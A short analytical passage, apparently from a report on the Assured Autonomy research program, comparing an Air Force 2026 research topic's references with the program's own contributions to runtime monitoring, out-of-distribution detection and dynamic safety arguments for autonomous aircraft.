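The Air Force's 2026 topic cites nine references, none of them a publication from Assured Autonomy. They include the laboratory's 2013 study, the safety-filter tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, and work on aircraft that follow the ASTM standard. Some of the cited researchers, including Koutsoukos, also took part in the program, but the references suggest that the Air Force is drawing on a line of research older than it.

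That line of work mainly concerns monitors that track the aircraft's behavior. Assured Autonomy's more distinctive contributions were detectors for unfamiliar camera images, estimates of whether a proof still applies, and safety arguments that change during operation. These have the weakest public evidence of progress toward a fielded vehicle, although a vehicle that depended on a neural network for perception would need them.
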